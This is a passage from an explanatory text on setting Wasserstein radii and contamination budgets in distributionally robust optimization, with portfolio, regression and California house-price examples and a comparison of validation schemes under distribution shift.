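The choice of Wasserstein radius can completely change an investment portfolio, even though it may hardly change an inventory order. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) studied an investor who uses a sample of past returns to divide money among ten assets. They compared several ways of setting the radius from the sample. All of them address sampling error, the mismatch between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it. A planner might hope to use one of these methods to set a contamination budget, which also determines the size of an ambiguity set.

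### What an opponent can do with a radius

Suppose an asset returned 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% in five past years. A Wasserstein ball around these returns with a radius of 1 percentage point contains every distribution that an opponent can reach by moving probability an average of at most 1 point. The opponent could lower all five returns by 1 point, or lower only the 2% return by 5 points, because a fifth of the probability times 5 points is also 1 point. They could also move 1% of the total probability from the 10% return to a loss of 90%, a distance of 100 points. In each case the average return falls from 6% to 5%, so an investor who cares only about the average loses the same amount.

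The investor in the study also cares about bad years, so minimises the average loss plus ten times the CVaR at 20%, which is the average loss in the worst fifth of years. Lowering every return by 1 point raises this CVaR by 1 point. Lowering only the worst fifth of returns by 5 points changes the average return by the same amount but raises the CVaR by 5 points. The worst-case distribution therefore lowers only the worst fifth of returns, and each point of radius adds 1 + 10 × 5 = 51 points to the worst-case objective.

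With ten assets, the study measures the distance between two sets of returns by adding up the changes in the individual assets. The opponent then does the most damage by spending the whole budget on the investor's largest holding. If returns have no upper or lower limit, the worst-case cost is

cost on the sample + 51 · r · (largest weight),

where r is the radius and the weights are the shares of the money in each asset. At r = 0.01, which is 1 percentage point, the added term is 0.51 for an investor who puts everything into one asset and 0.051 for one who holds ten equal shares. A larger radius therefore leads to more diversification. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the portfolio approaches equal shares as the radius grows, at which point the investor is ignoring the data.

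The radius matters here because the added term depends on the portfolio. In the newsvendor problem without a ceiling on demand, that term is the same for every order, so the radius doesn't change which order is best. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why ERM does surprisingly well in problems like the newsvendor.

### A penalty on the coefficients

Regression with absolute errors shows the same effect. The analyst predicts y by bx + s and minimises the average size of the errors y − bx − s. If an opponent moves a data point a distance t, the error changes by at most t√(1 + b²). The opponent can achieve this by moving the point directly away from the line, at a right angle to it. With an average distance of r, the worst-case average error is

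average error on the sample + r√(1 + b²).

A steep line is more vulnerable because it multiplies any change in x by a larger b. Suppose a line with slope 3 has an average error of 1.0 on the data and a line with slope 1 has an average error of 1.5. The steep line is better at r = 0, but at r = 0.4 its worst-case error is 2.26, compared with 2.07 for the flatter one. The flatter line has the lower worst-case error once r exceeds 0.29.

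Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove a general version for several explanatory variables. The penalty is r times the size of the vector (b₁, …, b_d, −1). How this size is calculated depends on how the user measures distance between data points. If the distance is the largest change in any one variable, the penalty is r(1 + |b₁| + … + |b_d|). Apart from the constant, this is the penalty in the lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets many to zero.

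Their result also covers quantile regression, which weights errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other. The radius can then affect the intercept as well as the slopes if the user limits the root-mean-square distance that data points move (a Wasserstein distance of order 2) instead of the average distance (order 1). In one simulation, the true intercept was 6.41 and the loss weighted predictions that were too low nine times as heavily as predictions that were too high. With 100 cases and a radius of 0.1, the average estimated intercept was 5.11 for ERM, 5.40 for regression with only the penalty and 7.63 for the full robust method. The robust intercept was further from the truth than the penalised one, but Zhang and colleagues report a lower test loss for the robust method because its errors were in the less heavily weighted direction.

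### Covering the true distribution

The most cautious way to set the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. The worst-case cost is then an upper limit on the true expected cost with at least that probability, for all portfolios at once. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take the radius from a theorem on how quickly a sample approaches the distribution it came from. For more than two assets and a large enough sample,

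r = [ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n)]^(1/d),

where n is the number of observations, d the number of assets and β the allowed probability of failure. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the distribution, which must fall off roughly exponentially or faster.

The exponent 1/d makes the radius shrink very slowly as the sample grows. With ten assets, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, and at n = 10,000 the radius is 0.40 with the constants left out. The radius shrinks slowly because points in ten dimensions are far apart. Dividing the range of each asset's returns into three parts gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 leaves most of them empty, and some of the true probability is always far from the nearest data point.

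Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using this radius in practice. The known constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula doesn't depend on the particular sample. The bound on the loss can also hold when the true distribution is outside the ball. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, add that this choice of radius doesn't depend on the loss function, so an investor and an engineer with the same data would get the same radius.

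If returns are continuous, a ball based on the KL divergence could not contain the true distribution, because every distribution in the ball must give positive probability to each exact return in the sample.

### The Wasserstein profile function

A much smaller radius is enough if the ball only has to be large enough for the decision in question. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy developed a method on this principle, the Wasserstein profile function, which Blanchet and colleagues explain in their tutorial. The ball need not contain the true distribution. It only has to contain some distribution under which the truly best decision would be optimal. For a smooth convex loss, the method has four steps:

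1. Write down the condition that identifies the best decision θ, which is that the average slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero.
2. For each θ, find the shortest Wasserstein distance from the sample to a distribution that satisfies this condition. As a function of θ, this distance is the profile function.
3. Work out how the distance at the truly best θ varies from one sample to another. In large samples, n times its square follows a distribution that the analyst can estimate.
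4. Take the 95th percentile of that distribution, divide it by n and use the square root as the radius.

The best θ is unknown, so step 3 uses the ERM estimate instead. The analyst computes the gradient of the loss at this estimate for each data point, estimates the covariance of these gradients, and draws from a normal distribution with that covariance.

Estimating an average is the simplest example. Under squared error, the best decision θ for a distribution is its mean. The smallest change that gives the sample a mean of θ is to shift every point by the same amount, so the profile function is the distance between θ and the sample average. At the true mean, this distance is the sampling error of the average. With 10,000 cases, each consisting of ten independent normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1, the error is below 0.043 in 95% of samples. In those samples, the ball with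 radius 0.043 contains a distribution with the right mean, though the true distribution may be far outside it.

For linear regression with squared errors, Blanchet and colleagues give a formula for the distribution in step 3. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated explanatory variables, each with variance 1, and only their values can be perturbed. If the noise variance equals the sum of the squared coefficients, the 95th percentile in step 4 is 9.15. With 10,000 cases, the radius is √(9.15/10,000) = 0.030.

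In general, the radius is of order n^(−1/2), whatever the number of dimensions. Leaving out the constants, that is 0.01 for n = 10,000, compared with 0.40 for a ball that covers the true distribution of ten assets. The number of dimensions still affects the constant, but often only mildly. When there are far more variables than cases, one version of the method gives a radius of

2.75 · z / √n,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.025/d. Going from a thousand variables to a million raises z from 4.06 to 5.45, so the radius grows by about a third. Statisticians had already derived the same formula for setting the penalty in a form of the lasso, without any reference to Wasserstein balls. This agreement is good evidence that the method gives sensible radii for sampling error.

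The tutorial also explains that if the radius shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the robust estimate soon becomes indistinguishable from ERM, and if it shrinks more slowly, the estimate approaches the truth only as fast as the radius shrinks. With a radius of order n^(−1/10), an analyst would need 1,024 times as much data to halve the error. At n^(−1/2), the robust estimate differs from ERM by about as much as the sampling error, and the difference favours decisions that are less sensitive to changes in the data.

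A radius that shrinks at a good rate can still be too large to use. Zhang and colleagues prove that a radius of almost the same order, with an extra logarithmic factor, makes the worst-case loss an upper limit on the true loss for all coefficients at once. Their constant includes the term 360√(d + 2). For absolute-error regression with ten explanatory variables and 10,000 cases, this term alone makes the radius more than 12. The bound shows how the radius should shrink, but an analyst who used its value would get a very conservative model.

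### Holdout and cross-validation

The portfolio study therefore also uses the data to choose the radius. Its simulated market has ten assets, with average returns from 3% to 30% in steps of 3%. Assets with higher average returns are riskier, and a common market factor affects all ten. The returns are normally distributed, so the experimenters can calculate any portfolio's true objective value. They repeated each experiment on 200 simulated samples.

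They first tried a range of fixed radii on samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations. As the radius increased, the true cost of the chosen portfolio fell at first and then rose again. They also recorded how often the worst-case cost was at least as high as the true cost. This frequency, which they call reliability, rose sharply towards 100% near the radius with the lowest true cost. They found this pattern in every simulation but could not prove that it must occur.

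An investor can't see the true cost, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested two ways of estimating the best radius from the sample, each with 28 candidates between 0 and 0.9:

- With the holdout method, the investor fits a portfolio for each radius on 80% of the data and measures its cost on the other 20%. The portfolio with the lowest cost wins, and the investor uses it without refitting.
- With five-fold cross-validation, each fold chooses its own radius, and the investor averages the five radii and refits on all the data. The usual procedure averages the losses instead.

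The holdout method leaves very little validation data when the sample is small. With 30 observations, the validation set has only six. The CVaR that dominates the investor's cost is computed from the worst fifth of those six, which is little more than one observation, so it depends almost entirely on a single bad year.

Even so, the portfolios chosen with the holdout method tended to have lower true costs than those chosen with ERM or with a competing DRO method based on a statistical test of fit. ERM underestimated the true costs of its own portfolios, particularly in small samples. Compared with the holdout method, cross-validation lowered the true cost only slightly, but it made the worst-case cost a much more reliable upper limit on the true cost. It also takes five times as much computation.

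An investor may care more about a reliable upper limit on cost than about the lowest expected cost. For such an investor, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap. They draw 50 samples with replacement from the original data, each the same size as the original. Each resample leaves out about a third of the observations, which serve as validation data. For a target reliability of 90%, the investor picks the smallest radius at which the worst-case cost exceeds the validation cost in at least 45 of the 50 resamples. In the simulations, the true reliability was noticeably higher than the target at both 90% and 75%. The resamples overlap and so are not independent, which may explain the excess.

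Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, propose choosing the budget by looking at both the mean and the variance of future rewards. They study ambiguity sets based on divergences such as KL, not on the Wasserstein distance. A small amount of robustness greatly reduces the variance and has a much smaller effect on the mean. Their method uses the bootstrap to estimate both for each budget, so the user can see how much average reward they would give up for each reduction in variance, but they must still decide how much variance matters. In their examples, choosing the budget with the best estimated mean often gave too little robustness, while fixing a confidence level such as 90% in advance could give far too much.

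Cross-validation also has theoretical weaknesses. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the holdout method and leave-one-out cross-validation can fail to identify the right regression model even with unlimited data. They also say it is unclear whether a small fixed number of folds, such as five, suits every sample size.

In simulations, though, five-fold cross-validation tracks the best radius well. Zhang and colleagues ran a quantile regression with 30 explanatory variables on samples of 10 to 10,000 cases, with 100 trials at each size. From 38 candidates between 0.001 and 2, they recorded the radius that cross-validation chose and the one with the lowest test loss. They also found the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss was a valid upper limit in at least 95% of trials. All three shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. By comparison, a radius that covers the full distribution of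 all 31 variables, including the response, would be of order n^(−1/31), or 0.74 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

The radii in the portfolio study shrank at about the same rate, which the formula for the worst-case cost explains. For a fixed portfolio, the cost on the sample is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n, so adding a term of that order is enough to compensate.

### More data and the same contamination

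The user can adjust both a radius and a contamination budget. Experience with radii shows that a budget with a formal guarantee can be far larger than the one that works best.

But the radii above allow for sampling error, which shrinks as the investor gathers more data, while the contamination rate in deployment does not depend on the amount of data.

Suppose that, after the investor chooses a portfolio, a new kind of crash starts to occur in 1% of years and lowers every asset's return by 50 percentage points. In the study's units, this moves 1% of the probability a distance of 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the new distribution is 0.05 away from the old one. If cross-validation picked a radius of 0.09 with 30 observations, a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n will be 0.009 with 3,000. The larger ball contains the new distribution, with some room left for sampling error, but the smaller one does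 not. The investor with a hundred times as much data therefore has less protection against an equally likely crash.

In both sets of simulations, small radii were right for large samples because the training and test data came from the same distribution. As with the hospital's epidemic patients, the investor can't use random folds to foresee a crash that is not in the data. The house-price study, which also tests a Wasserstein method, holds out whole regions instead of random folds.

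### A radius does not fix a contamination rate

Even someone who knew the right radius for a future shift could not read a contamination rate from it. A radius of 1 allows 1% of the cases to move 100 units, or 10% to move 10 units, or half of them to move 2. The loss function determines which of these does the most harm. If all the data start at zero, the average losses are:

| Loss | 1% move 100 | 10% move 10 | 50% move 2 |
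|---|---|---|---|
| The distance from zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The square of that distance | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 if the distance is at least 2, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the squared loss, the opponent moves as few cases as possible, each as far as possible. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this example to show that the worst-case loss can be infinite for every radius above zero. With the yes-or-no loss, the opponent moves as many cases as possible, each just far enough to reach the threshold. The same radius can therefore correspond to a contamination rate near 0% or 50%, depending on the loss.

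The order of the distance also affects how far cases can move. At order 2, a radius of 1 allows 1% of the cases to move only 10 units, because 0.01 × 10² = 1. As the order increases without limit, the radius becomes the furthest that any case can move, so a distribution with even a tiny share of cases moved further than that is outside the ball.

Converting a contamination rate into a radius requires a limit on how far contaminated cases can be from clean ones. Without one, even 1% contamination can be outside a ball of any radius. If that distance is at most D, an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε·D covers every kind of contamination at rate ε. With D = 100 and a rate of 5%, the radius is 5. But this ball also contains the distribution in which every case moves by 5, so the portfolio may be more conservative in order to guard against a shift the user never expected. Outlier-robust Wasserstein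 DRO avoids conflating outliers with small shifts in the training data by setting the outlier fraction separately from the radius.

### A conformal correction as a reference radius

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* offers a simple way to roughly gauge the scale of a radius. It considers how to find a threshold that a future score will stay below with, say, 90% probability. The analyst has a set of past scores, called calibration scores, and wants the threshold to be high enough in 95% of such sets.

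The 90th percentile of the calibration scores is too low about half the time. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching guarantees to predictions, corrects this by using a higher percentile. With 1,000 scores, one version uses the 93.9th percentile. The DRO method instead adds a radius to the 90th percentile, here the furthest any score can move. The two methods therefore give the same threshold when the radius equals the difference between the conformal threshold and the 90th percentile.

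For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this difference is about 0.039. For exponentially distributed scores with a mean of 1, it is about 0.5, because high scores are further apart. The paper proposes the difference as a reference or starting value for choosing a practical radius, but says it is not in general a certified radius. The conformal correction makes one percentile high enough, which doesn't guarantee that the whole true distribution is inside the ball. A certified radius for the evenly spread scores is 0.043, but calculating it requires a lower limit on the density of the scores, which analysts usually don't know.

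Small differences in the radius can matter a great deal. In an experiment with an image classifier, each score was between 0 and 1, and the threshold determined which of 1,000 labels the method listed as possible for an image. The aim was to reach 90% coverage in at least 90% of trials. Coverage reached 90% in 90.6% of trials with a radius of 0.02 and in 96.5% with a radius of 0.03. But with a radius of 0.03, the threshold exceeded 1 in 6% of trials, and the method then listed all 1,000 labels.

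The conformal correction can guide only the part of the radius that deals with sampling error. Like that error, it shrinks as the number of calibration scores grows. To allow for a later shift, the paper adds a separate term:

threshold = 90th percentile + r + η,

where η is the furthest that the shift can move any score. For evenly spread scores, going from 1,000 to 100,000 of them reduces the certified r from 0.043 to 0.0043, but η stays the same. The user has to supply η from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or try several values.

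Another model, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, separates how far scores move from how many move. It allows every score to move by up to η and a share ρ to move anywhere. Again, η raises the threshold directly, while ρ raises the percentile, so with ρ = 5% the analyst starts from the 95th percentile instead of the 90th. ρ is much closer to a contamination budget than a Wasserstein radius is, because it covers Huber contamination at any rate up to ρ. It must be below 10% here, because 90% coverage can't be guaranteed if a larger share of scores can be arbitrarily high.

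The experimenters tested this model by calibrating on 1,000 clean images and then adding noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They set η to 0.002 and ρ to 0.02 because these values brought one of the methods just to 90% coverage at the mildest level. This is oracle selection because it uses the corrupted test images. A conformal method with these two budgets met its guarantee at the two mildest levels for all three corruptions, but failed increasingly often at higher levels. Ordinary conformal prediction, which makes no allowance for shift, had 87% coverage under noise at the mildest level and 50% at the most severe.

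## Predicting house prices in a region left out of training

In an experiment on California house prices, Chen and colleagues chose robustness budgets with a structured split, which holds out whole places, periods or sources instead of random cases. For two of their methods, choosing a poor budget did more harm than choosing the wrong method would have.

### Random folds and geographic blocks

Suppose an analyst has data on 10,000 districts in the eastern half of a state and assigns them to folds at random. Nearly every held-out district has close neighbours in the training folds, with similar incomes and prices, so a budget tuned by cross-validation on these folds accounts only for sampling error.

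The analyst could instead divide the map into a grid and hold out whole squares, so that the model has to predict prices in one area from data on others. A budget that lowers this validation error also helps against geographic differences, at least those within the eastern half.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, point out that a random split makes the training and validation cases exchangeable even if future cases will not be exchangeable with them. To show the effect, they split each of nine regression data sets at random into three parts, for fitting a model, calibrating its prediction intervals to 95% coverage, and testing. They reweighted the test cases towards one end of the direction in which the features vary most. Even mild reweighting often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

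Random splits can mislead even without a shift if cases come in clusters. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines, with many rows of data per engine. When they calibrated one method's 95% intervals on whole engines left out of training, the intervals covered 96% of cases from new engines. When they calibrated on random rows, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% at the worst stage of engine life. Rows from an engine in the training data are easier to predict than rows from a new one, so the prediction errors on the calibration rows were too small.

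Holding out blocks can also be too pessimistic. If the analyst only wants to predict prices in missing districts within the eastern half, those districts will have neighbours in the training data, so block folds exaggerate the error and may lead to an overly cautious budget.

### The experiment

Each case in the California data is a census district with eight features, and the outcome is its median house price. Chen and colleagues sorted the districts by longitude, trained and tuned on the eastern 50%, left out the next 30%, and tested on the western 20%. The gap reduces the correlation that proximity creates between training and test districts. Testing farther west also changes the mix of coastal and inland areas. Longitude is one of the standard eight features, so every test district lies outside the training range on at least that feature.

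To choose the budgets, Chen and colleagues laid a 6 × 6 grid over the eastern region. Two squares were empty, which left 34 blocks, and they divided these into three folds. They chose the budget with the lowest mean absolute error, averaged over the three held-out folds. The main candidates were:

- for their contamination method and for CVaR, eight shares from 2.5% to 20%, in steps of 2.5 percentage points;
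- for Wasserstein DRO, eight radii from 0.05 to 3;
- for ridge regression, eight penalties from 0.01 to 100.

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty times the sum of the squared slopes. Its penalty has a similar role to the Wasserstein radius, which also penalises the slopes, though ridge isn't a DRO method as used here. All the methods fit a linear formula, so they differ mainly in how they choose the slopes.

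### When the budget has no effect on the line

As in the newsvendor problem, the contamination method minimises (1 − ε) times the average error plus ε times the worst error within a bounded region. What ε does depends on the region. Chen and colleagues set separate limits for features and prices: an ellipsoid for the eight features and an interval for the price. With a single feature, the worst error of the line bx + s is then

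|m_y − b·m_x − s| + r + tσ|b|,

where m_x and m_y are the centres of the feature and price regions, r is half the width of the price interval, σ is the feature's standard deviation, and t is how many standard deviations the feature region extends. The first term disappears if the line passes through the centre. The last term grows with the slope, because the opponent can combine an extreme feature with a price at the wrong end of the interval. A larger budget therefore leads to a flatter line.

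A more obvious choice is a single ellipsoid around features and prices together. Chen and colleagues prove (Lemma G.3) that with this choice, the budget has no effect on the fitted line for a class of distributions that includes the normal.

Suppose the feature and the price are normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. For a line through the centre with slope b, the errors have a standard deviation of

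S = √(1 − 1.2b + b²).

The average absolute error is 0.80·S. If the ellipse extends to three standard deviations, the worst error inside it is 3·S. Leaving out the small effect of averaging only over the ellipse, the method minimises

(1 − ε) · 0.80·S + ε · 3·S = (0.80 + 2.20ε) · S.

The budget only multiplies S by a constant, so the best slope is always the one that minimises S. That slope is 0.6, the same as in ordinary least squares. With separate limits of three standard deviations for the feature and the price, the worst error is 3 + 3|b| instead, and the slope does depend on the budget:

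| Budget ε | Slope with one ellipse | Slope with separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 15% or more | 0.60 | 0 |

The single ellipse follows the relationship between feature and price in the training data. A district with a high feature value and a very low price lies outside the ellipse, so the opponent can't use it. But the analyst would see such districts if the relationship changed in the new region.

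Cross-validation cannot tune a budget that has no effect, because all eight candidates would produce the same line and the same validation error, apart from numerical noise. An analyst who saw the same error at every budget might conclude that the model was robust at any of them. Comparing the fitted slopes would show that changing the budget had not changed the fit.

Real data meet the lemma's conditions only roughly. When Chen and colleagues used a single ellipsoid on the California data, the test errors barely changed with the budget and stayed close to those of ridge regression with a small penalty. When they used a box with separate limits for every feature and the price, the errors did change with the budget, but less steadily, especially at small budgets. With the box, a small change in ε can switch the solution from one corner of the problem to another.

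### Selected and oracle results

The table gives test errors in the west, in units of $10,000. The tail error is the average of the largest 2% of errors. For the oracle results, Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of budgets and picked the one with the lowest tail error on the test data, using the average error to break ties.

| Method | Average error, selected | Average error, oracle | Cost of selection | Tail error, selected | Tail error, oracle |
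|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination method | 10.69 | 9.31 | 1.38 | 23.89 | 21.23 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 12.32 | 9.81 | 2.51 | 26.50 | 22.55 |
| Ridge regression | 13.20 | 9.99 | 3.21 | 27.66 | 23.99 |
| KL DRO | 12.66 | 11.11 | 1.55 | 27.64 | 22.41 |
| CVaR | 12.99 | 11.89 | 1.10 | 27.25 | 26.47 |
| χ² DRO | 12.68 | 13.13 | −0.45 | 27.68 | 27.77 |
| ERM | 12.66 | 12.66 | 0 | 27.66 | 27.66 |

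With budgets chosen by validation, the contamination method's average error was about $107,000, 13% below Wasserstein DRO and 19% below ridge. With oracle budgets, its lead shrank to 5% and 7%, and the three methods were within $6,800 of each other. Choosing budgets by validation instead of by oracle raised the error of Wasserstein DRO by $25,100 and that of ridge by $32,100. Most of the contamination method's lead therefore came from a better-chosen budget.

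The oracle's contamination budget of 5%, Wasserstein radius of 2 and ridge penalty of 5 were all among the validation candidates, so its wider range doesn't explain these losses. The different criterion doesn't explain them either, because the oracle's choices had much lower average errors than the budgets picked by validation, even though it minimised tail error. An oracle that minimised average error would have made the losses the same or larger. The wider range did matter for CVaR, where the oracle chose 50% and the highest validation candidate was 20%.

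The χ² method uses a ball based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. Its row looks inconsistent because the oracle should give the lowest tail error, but its 27.77 is higher than the 27.68 from validation. With a budget of zero, the method is the same as ERM, which has a tail error of 27.66, and zero was among the validation candidates. Either the oracle's range left out the smallest budgets or the row contains a mistake.

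Chen and colleagues averaged the results over 100 repetitions, but they used the same training and test districts every time, and ERM's results did not vary at all. The experiment therefore tests only one shift, from east to west, although the contamination method also did well when they narrowed the gap to 20%, 10% or zero.

The oracle's ridge penalty of 5 suggests why validation did so badly. If the features were uncorrelated, that penalty would shrink every slope to a sixth of its least-squares value. The resulting model leaves out most of the relationship between features and prices in the east. It would presumably do poorly on held-out eastern blocks, where that relationship mostly holds, but it did well in the west. Wasserstein DRO reduces to ERM at a radius of zero, and its error at the selected radius was close to ERM's, so validation probably selected a small radius there too.

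The contamination method may have benefited from its list of candidate budgets. The smallest was 2.5%, which already flattens the line noticeably in the one-feature example, whereas ridge could choose a penalty of 0.01, which does almost nothing. If the least protection works best on eastern blocks, a method whose list starts at a stronger setting will end up with more protection. Whoever writes the list then supplies some of the information about the shift.

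### Whether the blocks resemble the new region

Block validation assumes that the new region will differ from the known ones in much the same way as they differ from each other. In California, there were reasons to doubt this even before the test results. Chen and colleagues left a wide gap between the training and test regions but none between the blocks. With a third of the blocks held out, nearly every held-out block will border a training block if the folds are random. Most held-out blocks also lie within the range of longitudes used for training, while the whole test region lies outside it. Predicting prices in the test region therefore required extrapolation, which the folds mostly did not test.

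Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tuning with random folds, so the experiment doesn't show how much the blocks helped. Even with the blocks, tuning chose a ridge penalty that did worse than ERM, although a much better one was among the candidates.

An analyst who knows the direction of the coming shift can use a more relevant split. In California, the analyst could train on the far east and validate on the western edge of the training region, with a gap between them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does something similar by reserving one environment for validation. In some of its experiments, the researchers control the strength of a misleading pattern in the data and set its strength in validation between the training and test levels. The validation data then shift in the right direction, but only because the researchers know what the test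 environment will be like.

The analyst can also test the whole procedure by treating the western edge as the deployment region. They would choose a budget by block validation on the remaining data, then compare it with the budget that works best on the edge. If the two are far apart, block validation fails even for a nearby region, and there is little reason to trust it for a more distant one. A close match is weaker evidence, since the real shift may be of a different kind.

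### Held-out domains in image classification

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ways of choosing settings on seven image data sets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain for testing, trained each method with 20 random combinations of settings, and chose among these in three ways. One used a random sample of held-back images from all the training domains. Another, leave-one-domain-out, held out each training domain in turn and averaged the accuracies, much as Chen and colleagues did with blocks. The last was an oracle. For ERM, whose settings include the learning rate, the test accuracies were:

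| | Random validation images | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven data sets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Average of the other six | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

Holding out domains for validation did worse than random validation, mainly because of Colored MNIST. In this artificial data set of handwritten digits, colour helps predict the label, but the strength and even the direction of the link depend on the domain. The data set has only three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another held out for validation, each model trains on a single domain and cannot learn that the link can change. On the other six data sets, holding out domains did worse by less than one percentage point.

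Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results are a reason not to assume that a structured split must be better than random validation, although they don't conclude that random validation is the right method. Each structured split leaves fewer domains to train on, and two or three domains are a very small sample of those that might appear later. They also argue that a method for new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. In the California results, the ranking of ridge and ERM depends entirely on how the analyst picks the penalty.

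Leave-one-domain-out validation also takes a lot of computing. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) notes that recent studies rarely report it for this reason. In the paper's results on DomainNet, a large data set, four of the six methods tested both ways lost less than one point of accuracy compared with random validation, but MMD fell from 39.4% to 23.4%.

### Tuning twelve methods on source data only

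Lawal and colleagues tested directly whether gains on validation data carry over to new conditions. They compared 12 methods for producing 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering data sets, and tuned every method that had settings to choose using only the source data, meaning data from the original conditions. They then tested the methods in three situations:

- no shift, with test cases from the same conditions as the training data;
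- a soft shift, which usually made some conditions more common but still overlapped with the training data;
- a hard shift, with conditions that were absent or barely represented in training, such as higher ship speeds, older concrete or a new kind of engine fault.

They scored the intervals on width and on how far they missed, and compared each tuned model with the same method at its default settings. Eight methods, seven data sets and five repetitions gave 280 comparisons per situation:

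| Situation | Correlation between validation gain and test gain | Tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under a hard shift, a gain on source data barely predicted the test results. The average effect of tuning was close to zero, but individual effects were large. Tuning one method made its score 419% worse on ship data and 60% better on building-heating data. The tuned setting controlled how the model behaves far from its training data, and the source data contained no cases there.

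This result is relevant to California, where the test region also lies beyond the training range. But it concerns settings such as tree depth and network width, not robustness budgets. Lawal and colleagues split the source data at random for tuning, except for the engines, which they kept whole. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on ordinary validation before a hard shift, but it does not show whether a split along ship speed or concrete age would have done better. They recommend testing models on such a split and reporting results for several settings when the model will have to extrapolate.

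### Reweighting the validation cases

If the analyst has the features of some deployment cases, but not their outcomes, importance-weighted cross-validation can use them. As Lawal and colleagues explain, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed this method in 2007. It multiplies the loss on each validation case by

w(x) = (density of x in deployment) / (density of x in training),

so that cases resembling the deployment data count for more. Suppose 80% of training districts are inland and 20% are coastal, and deployment reverses these shares. Inland districts get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and coastal ones a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With these invented errors, the weighting changes the choice of budget:

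| Budget | Inland error | Coastal error | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 16 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Large | 10 | 12 | 10.4 | 11.6 |

The weighted average estimates the error in deployment if the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. The coastal districts now dominate the average, which reduces the effective sample size. The usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 308 for 1,000 districts.

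The method fails if deployment includes feature values that never occur in training, because the weight is then infinite. In California, longitude alone is enough to cause this, since the longitudes in the left-out region don't appear in the training data. Leaving longitude out of the weights would make them finite, but would not correct for a change in the relationship between features and prices. For example, an inland town and a seaside town can have the same incomes and the same kind of houses at very different prices. Lawal and colleagues stress that no check based on features alone can detect such a change.

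A related method in their results reweights calibration cases and gives no finite interval when the weights leave too little data. On the five data sets that required extrapolation, it gave no finite interval for 98% of test cases. This seems reasonable given the lack of information, but it leaves the decision to someone else.

### The average fold or the worst fold

Chen and colleagues chose the budget with the lowest average error over the three folds. An analyst could instead choose the one with the lowest error on its worst fold, which is close to what they do with groups of people in their experiment on toxic comments. Here are three budgets with invented errors:

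| Budget | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 6 | 13 | 8.0 | 13 | 3 |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 11 | 8.3 | 11 | 2 |
| Large | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 | 5 |

The average favours the small budget, the worst fold favours the large one, and minimax regret favours the medium one.

Averaging makes sense if the new region is like a random draw from the same population as the known regions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that leave-one-domain-out assumes the training and test domains come from one distribution over domains, and that it aims for the best expected performance. Chen and colleagues selected the western end of California for its location, so it is not a random draw from the state's regions.

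Choosing the budget with the lowest worst-fold error does not require assigning probabilities to the folds. If a model's error is at most 10 on every fold, it is at most 10 on any mixture of them. But a new region may not be a mixture of old ones. A fold can also be the worst because its prices are unusually hard to predict at any budget, and it then determines the choice even if the budget barely changes its error. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the best error achieved on each fold from the error at each budget.

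The number of folds also matters. With 34 blocks in three folds, each fold's error is an average over 11 or 12 blocks, which may hide a single very unusual block. Using the worst error among the 34 individual blocks would be stricter, but small blocks give noisy errors, so the largest of the 34 would partly reflect chance.

Cauchois and colleagues take the worst-case approach further by searching the data for difficult subsets instead of fixing the groups in advance. They use these subsets to set the radius of an ambiguity set, which determines how wide a model's prediction intervals should be. One version has four steps:

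1. Score each validation case by the size of the model's error.
2. On half of the cases, regress the scores on the features to find a direction in which the errors grow.
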